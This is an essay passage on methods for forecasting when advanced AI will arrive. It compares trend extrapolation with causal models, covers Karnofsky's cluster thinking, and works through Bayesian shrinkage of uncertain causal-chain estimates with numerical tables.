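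The rule leaves more room for causal chains than its name suggests, because forecasters who follow it should use all relevant knowledge. But commentators doubted that it applies everywhere. *Is there a golden rule* accepts its main ideas but describes a causal regression model that became less accurate with the recommended caution. Another commentary, *The golden rule of forecasting* (2015), says the approach mainly extrapolates from the present and raises the problem of highly improbable events. A war that stops most chip production would be such an event.

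### Following the best causal model

Yudkowsky argues against relying on trends because a trend has causes, and can't continue unchanged if those causes change. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of computing power stayed on the same line even past the point where computers would be a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would supply the inventions needed to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards, because engineers produce the trend, and it should speed up if they work much faster.

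He compares this to a problem the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the American central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relation shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasting the effect of a new policy requires a model of the behaviour that produces the observed pattern.

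Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a deliberately naive calculation that resembles Solomonoff's. If engineers run on the computers they improve, and the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe this figure, and Ord's point about minimum generation times is one good reason not to. Yudkowsky concludes only that progress should be faster than the old trend, and he calls this kind of rough, directional prediction a "weak inside view".

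Lifland made a related objection to using METR's trend in time horizons to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Extrapolating the trend doesn't account for AI systems speeding up research before they become superhuman, or for each doubling taking less time than the last. The strength of this objection depends on which years the trend covers, because recent data already reflect some help from AI.

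Yudkowsky also complains that people who take the outside view choose different past cases and get different answers, which he calls "reference class tennis". Kurzweil compared advanced AI with Moore's law, and Hanson compared it with farming and industry. Another writer grouped it with beliefs that a new world was coming, which he said had always been wrong. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) had already argued that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005) replied, under the same title, that useful comparisons don't require nearly identical cases. He suggested looking at earlier predictions of events that people had called unprecedented.

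Causal models differ from one another too, and Yudkowsky concedes that complicated ones are hard to fit to limited data. He still prefers causal models because people can look for evidence about each proposed cause, whereas he sees no way to settle a dispute between two reference classes. That advantage is small if nobody can measure the causes, as is the case for many links in the chains that begin with war and regulation.

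### Combining several views

Holden Karnofsky describes a third approach in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. Sequence thinking puts everything into one model, in which X follows if A, B and C hold. Cluster thinking asks what several separate models imply, then weighs each conclusion by how likely it is to survive further investigation.

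His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar. She then reduces the space charity's figure by 95 per cent because it is speculative, by a further 75 per cent for doubts about the charity's competence, by 80 per cent for expert opinion and by 95 per cent for the record of similar charities. This divides the estimate by 8,000, but the imagined benefits are so large that it is still higher than the estimate for the vaccines. A cluster thinker counts the huge estimate as one weak point in the space charity's favour. She chooses the vaccines because most of the reliable evidence supports them.

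Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as important. A forecaster could similarly limit how far an untested causal chain moves a forecast date to a few months, however large an effect the chain implies.

Karnofsky's main reason is that one wrong or missing number can ruin a long calculation. He cites Hanson's argument for cryonics, which multiplies the probabilities of ten propositions, each between 50 and 80 per cent. If one of those probabilities is really 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson has left out a condition that unlikely, the result is far too high. Hanson prefers outside views of AI, so the same person may use different approaches for different subjects.

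Karnofsky also values sequence thinking because other people can check each assumption and because it can lead to unfamiliar conclusions that conventional opinion would reject. GiveWell uses it heavily when investigating a charity but less when making the final choice. Karnofsky says he has sometimes dismissed an idea as a naive chain of logic, then discovered how much research supported it.

He defends cluster thinking as a way to make better decisions, and says explicitly that it need not produce correct beliefs. Someone can choose the vaccine charity without settling on a probability of space colonisation. A forecaster has to give a probability or a date, so his argument only partly applies to forecasting.

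### Shrinking an uncertain estimate

Karnofsky had earlier given a more mathematical argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). It begins with the website BeerAdvocate, which at the time added ten imaginary average reviews, scoring 3.66 out of 5, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews got 3.97, and a beer with a hundred got 4.88. A beer's score stayed close to the average for beers in general until it had enough reviews to move it further.

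The same reasoning applies to a causal chain. Before studying the chain, a forecaster has some idea of how far mechanisms of this kind usually move a date. Statisticians call this the prior. Suppose it is a normal distribution centred on zero, so that the mechanism is equally likely to bring the date forward or push it back, with a standard deviation of *s*. The chain then implies a shift of *X*, and the error in that estimate is also normal, with a standard deviation of *e*. Bayes' rule gives the shift the forecaster should expect:

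expected shift = X × s² / (s² + e²)

GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, now at Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. The result is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). A precise estimate has a small variance, so it gets a large weight. The table uses a prior with a standard deviation of one month.

| Shift the chain implies | Error in the estimate | Shift in the forecast |
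|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 15 days |
| 12 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 10 days |
| 12 months | 12 months | 2.5 days |
| 10 years | 10 years | 6 hours |

When the error is as large as the estimate and *s* is 1, the formula becomes X/(X² + 1). Once X is above 1, a larger claim moves the forecast less, because its error grows too. If the error stayed at one month, a claim of ten years would move the forecast by five years. The limit on how far extreme claims move the forecast therefore comes from the assumption that they have larger errors, which is reasonable for a chain of guesses but not for every surprising result.

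In the formula, "error" means uncertainty about the average effect, not the randomness of the event itself. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, compares a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads with an investment that pays $100 if an unfamiliar company goes public. If the investor's best guess is that the company has a 50 per cent chance of going public, both have an expected value of $50. But further research could change the estimate for the company a great deal and would hardly change the estimate for the coin, so only the company's estimate needs much shrinking. If a forecaster knew that a war had exactly a 20 per cent chance of causing a delay of two and a half years, the average delay would be exactly six months, and that estimate would need no shrinking.

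Selection is another reason to distrust the chain with the largest estimated effect. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten mechanisms have no effect, and a forecaster estimates each effect with a standard error of 12 months. The largest estimate will average about 18 months. Shrinking the estimates toward a prior corrects for this if the prior is right.

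### When the formula misleads

The formula's result depends heavily on the prior. In the next table, only the prior's standard deviation changes. The chain is the same, with an estimate of 12 months and an error of 12 months.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Shift in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 days |
| 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 9.6 months |

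David Barry made this objection in the comments on the GiveWell post. He took an estimate that a type of charity saves a life for $100 and assumed this was among the best 5 per cent of results for such charities. The prior estimate would be about $4,500 per life if the middle 95 per cent of these charities varied in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they varied by a factor of 10. Barry thought much of the disagreement between GiveWell and a rival organisation, Giving What We Can, came from the choice of how much variation to assume.

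GiveWell accepts that priors are hard to justify, but argues that it is worse to claim to have no prior and take rough estimates literally. For technology forecasts, past shocks to trends offer some guidance on how wide the prior should be. Farmer and Lafond's results imply that a typical annual shock equals roughly ten months to a year of progress. If ten equally important, independent causes produced each year's shock, one cause would typically move the date by three or four months (12/√10 = 3.8). A prior of one month would then be too narrow, and with a wider prior the chain in the table would move the forecast by about a month. This estimate is rough because the number of causes is a guess and a mechanism that lasts for years can have a larger effect than a single year's shock.

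Toby Ord agreed with GiveWell that people should shrink estimates but objected to assuming that priors are always normal or lognormal. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of one month, a true effect of 12 months is practically impossible. In reality, many mechanisms probably hardly matter and a few matter enormously. Suppose the effects of 95 per cent of mechanisms have a standard deviation of one month, and those of the other 5 per cent have a standard deviation of two years. The estimate of 12 months with a 12-month error then moves the forecast by 12 days, compared with 2.5 days under the normal prior.

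These heavy tails matter even more when the evidence is good. With an error of one month, the normal prior gives a compromise of six months, which is six standard deviations from both the prior's centre and the estimate. A forecaster who gets this result should doubt either the prior or the stated error. Under the heavy-tailed prior, the forecaster concludes that the mechanism is one of the rare important ones and moves the date by almost the full 12 months.

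Karnofsky's 2014 paper uses heavy-tailed distributions in a worked example, and very uncertain estimates still have little influence. But he works with medians because the means of his distributions were unrealistically high, so the example is less useful for anyone who needs an average effect.

#### Many small chains

A forecaster who dismisses each small chain separately could miss a large total effect. *Expected value* gives the example of many different scratch-off lottery tickets. If their results are independent, the total winnings will be close to the sum of the tickets' expected values, even if most tickets win nothing.

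Suppose ten mechanisms are each estimated to bring a milestone forward by one month, with a standard error of three months. If the prior for each effect is centered on zero with a standard deviation of one month, each mechanism should move the forecast by about three days, for a total of one month, provided the effects and the errors are all independent. But if all ten mechanisms work by increasing the supply of capable researchers, their true effects may be nearly the same. In that case, ten estimates with independent errors are much stronger evidence about the shared effect than one estimate would be, and the total shift should be about five months.

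If the estimates also share an error, for instance because the same person overrated the value of extra researchers in all of them, the extra estimates add nothing and the total falls back to one month. Small chains can also cancel each other out, since some bring a date forward and others delay it.

### The median and the range

An indirect mechanism may be worth including in a forecast even if it hardly changes the central date. Suppose we expect a milestone in five years, with about a two-thirds chance that it arrives within two years of that date. The table adds three possible delays to this forecast, each with the same average length.

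| Possible delay | Average date moves by | Median date moves by | 95th percentile moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, certain | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2.5 years, with a 20% chance | 6 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 10 years, with a 5% chance | 6 months | 1.6 months | 2 years 9 months |

The 95th percentile is the date by which the milestone has a 95 per cent chance of arriving. A forecaster needs to account for the ten-year delay when publishing a range, but can nearly ignore it when publishing only a median. The range is often the best place to include a war or another unlikely disaster.

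A mechanism that could work in either direction may leave the median unchanged and only widen the range. For example, a war could delay AI by cutting off chip supplies or speed it up by leading governments to spend more on military AI. If its effect averages zero with a standard deviation of one year, the standard deviation of the forecast rises from two years to 2.2. A mechanism with a standard deviation of one month would widen the same forecast by only about 0.1 per cent, so a forecaster can leave it out.

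Weighting forecasts by their precision can make the combined range too narrow. Suppose a trend gives 2029 and a causal model gives 2045, each with a standard deviation of one year. The weighted average is 2037, with a standard deviation of about eight months, but that date is almost impossible under either model. A forecaster who thinks one of the models is right but doesn't know which should give each a 50 per cent chance and publish a range that covers both dates.

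*Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* similarly says that researchers still need to find out how far the Golden Rule's principles apply to probabilities and ranges. Staying close to the trend may be good advice for a median but bad advice for the ends of a range.

### Choosing what to work on

A causal chain that barely changes a forecast can still be worth studying or acting on. Suppose an accident has a 2 per cent chance of happening and would stop AI development for two and a half years, so the expected delay is only 18 days. If the accident would also cost $100 billion, a $1 million plan that reduced that loss by 1 per cent would have an expected benefit of $20 million.

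A factor can also have a large effect on a forecast without being a good thing to work on. Halving the growth of training compute would delay a five-year milestone by at least two years, but an individual researcher can do very little about how fast companies buy chips. Researchers can choose what to work on by multiplying how much their work would change the outcome by the importance of that change.

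The calculation for the plan still relies on a guessed probability and a guessed benefit, so its result also needs to be shrunk toward a prior. GiveWell's 2011 post partly addresses people who argue that preventing human extinction is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success justifies a donation. Karnofsky argues that multiplying a very rough estimate by a small probability, such as 1 in 10,000, may not be cautious enough, because the correct discount also depends on the estimate's error and the prior.

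Karnofsky nevertheless sees value in pursuing ideas that are probably wrong in their present form. Openly promoting an unfamiliar idea encourages others to test and improve it, which may do more good than quietly acting on it. A forecaster could therefore spend a month investigating the chain from AI to AI research while letting it move this year's published date by only a few weeks.

### What would settle the disagreement?

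Much of the dispute is about whether the future will resemble past cases. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A student's next essay easily passes this test. Next year's AI models probably pass it too, because companies will train them in much the same way as this year's. A forecast for ten years ahead may not, because AI could be doing most of the research by then, and no past data cover that situation.

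The best evidence on this question would be whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, after accounting for growth in compute. If AI led a growing share of research while progress stayed on its old trend, that would support Hanson's caution. METR's finding of faster improvement at Anthropic supports Yudkowsky, but it covers one company for less than a year, and the industry's best scores have risen steadily.

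People could also come to trust a causal model if it correctly forecast several years of progress. *The Outside View isn't magic* argues that past cases are mainly useful for revealing that a model is incomplete or its user is biased. When a situation recurs regularly, people can correct an incomplete model by adding variables and testing them. Biases are harder to remove, so even someone with a good model should compare its forecasts with the record. The essay also points out that Moore's law was a very strong trend that no compelling model explained, so the lack of an explanation is not enough reason to reject a trend.

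The dispute is also about whether errors in different links are correlated. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* traces disagreements about dates to five questions, including which trend to extrapolate, whether AI can speed up its own software research and how much regulation will slow progress. It puts the date in 2026–2029 for someone with three optimistic answers and after 2040 for someone with two pessimistic ones. This can't be quite right, because a person with three optimistic answers out of five also has two pessimistic ones.

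The essay is more convincing when it says that the five questions are not independent. If they were independent and each had an even chance of a favourable answer, all five answers would match only 6 per cent of the time. If one underlying fact decided them all, the answers would always match, so very early and very late dates would both be much more likely. Treating the answers as independent would therefore make the range of forecast dates too narrow.

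Forecasters can test for shared errors by asking different people about each link without telling them the rest of the chain. If the combined estimate is much lower than the proponent's, enthusiasm for the whole chain may have inflated the proponent's estimate of every link. Forecasters can also check whether a person who overestimated one link in an earlier forecast overestimated the others. Collecting more opinions helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. Averaging 144 independent estimates cuts a 12-month error to one month. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging can't reduce the error below about eight and a half months, however many estimates are collected.

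The remaining question is whether the causes missing from a model all push in one direction. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's forecasts left out faster, larger and better-designed artificial minds, all of which would speed up progress. Hanson replied that every model has to leave out important factors, and that omitting something doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but still thought these omissions made Hanson's estimates too low.

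Karnofsky expects omissions to have the opposite effect, because the conditions a plan overlooks usually make it less likely to work. The two are describing different kinds of omission. An overlooked link is another way for a chain to fail, so adding it usually moves the forecast back towards the trend, while adding a whole chain that the forecast left out can move the date either way.

Past forecast errors give some evidence about how omitted causal chains affect timing. Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later, which suggests that omitted chains don't generally push in one direction. They may do so within a particular field, though, since forecasts of energy technologies and AI benchmarks have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Among the mechanisms considered for AI, feedback from AI to research would make the forecast date earlier,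 while a conflict over Taiwan and limits on training would make it later.

A forecaster who expects omitted causes to favour earlier dates should move the centre of the prior instead of exaggerating each chain. Suppose the prior is centred on one month earlier, with a standard deviation of one month. Combining it with the chain that implies 12 months earlier, with a 12-month error, gives a total shift of about 33 days. Nearly all of that shift comes from the prior, so the forecaster needs evidence from outside the chain that omitted causes favour earlier dates.
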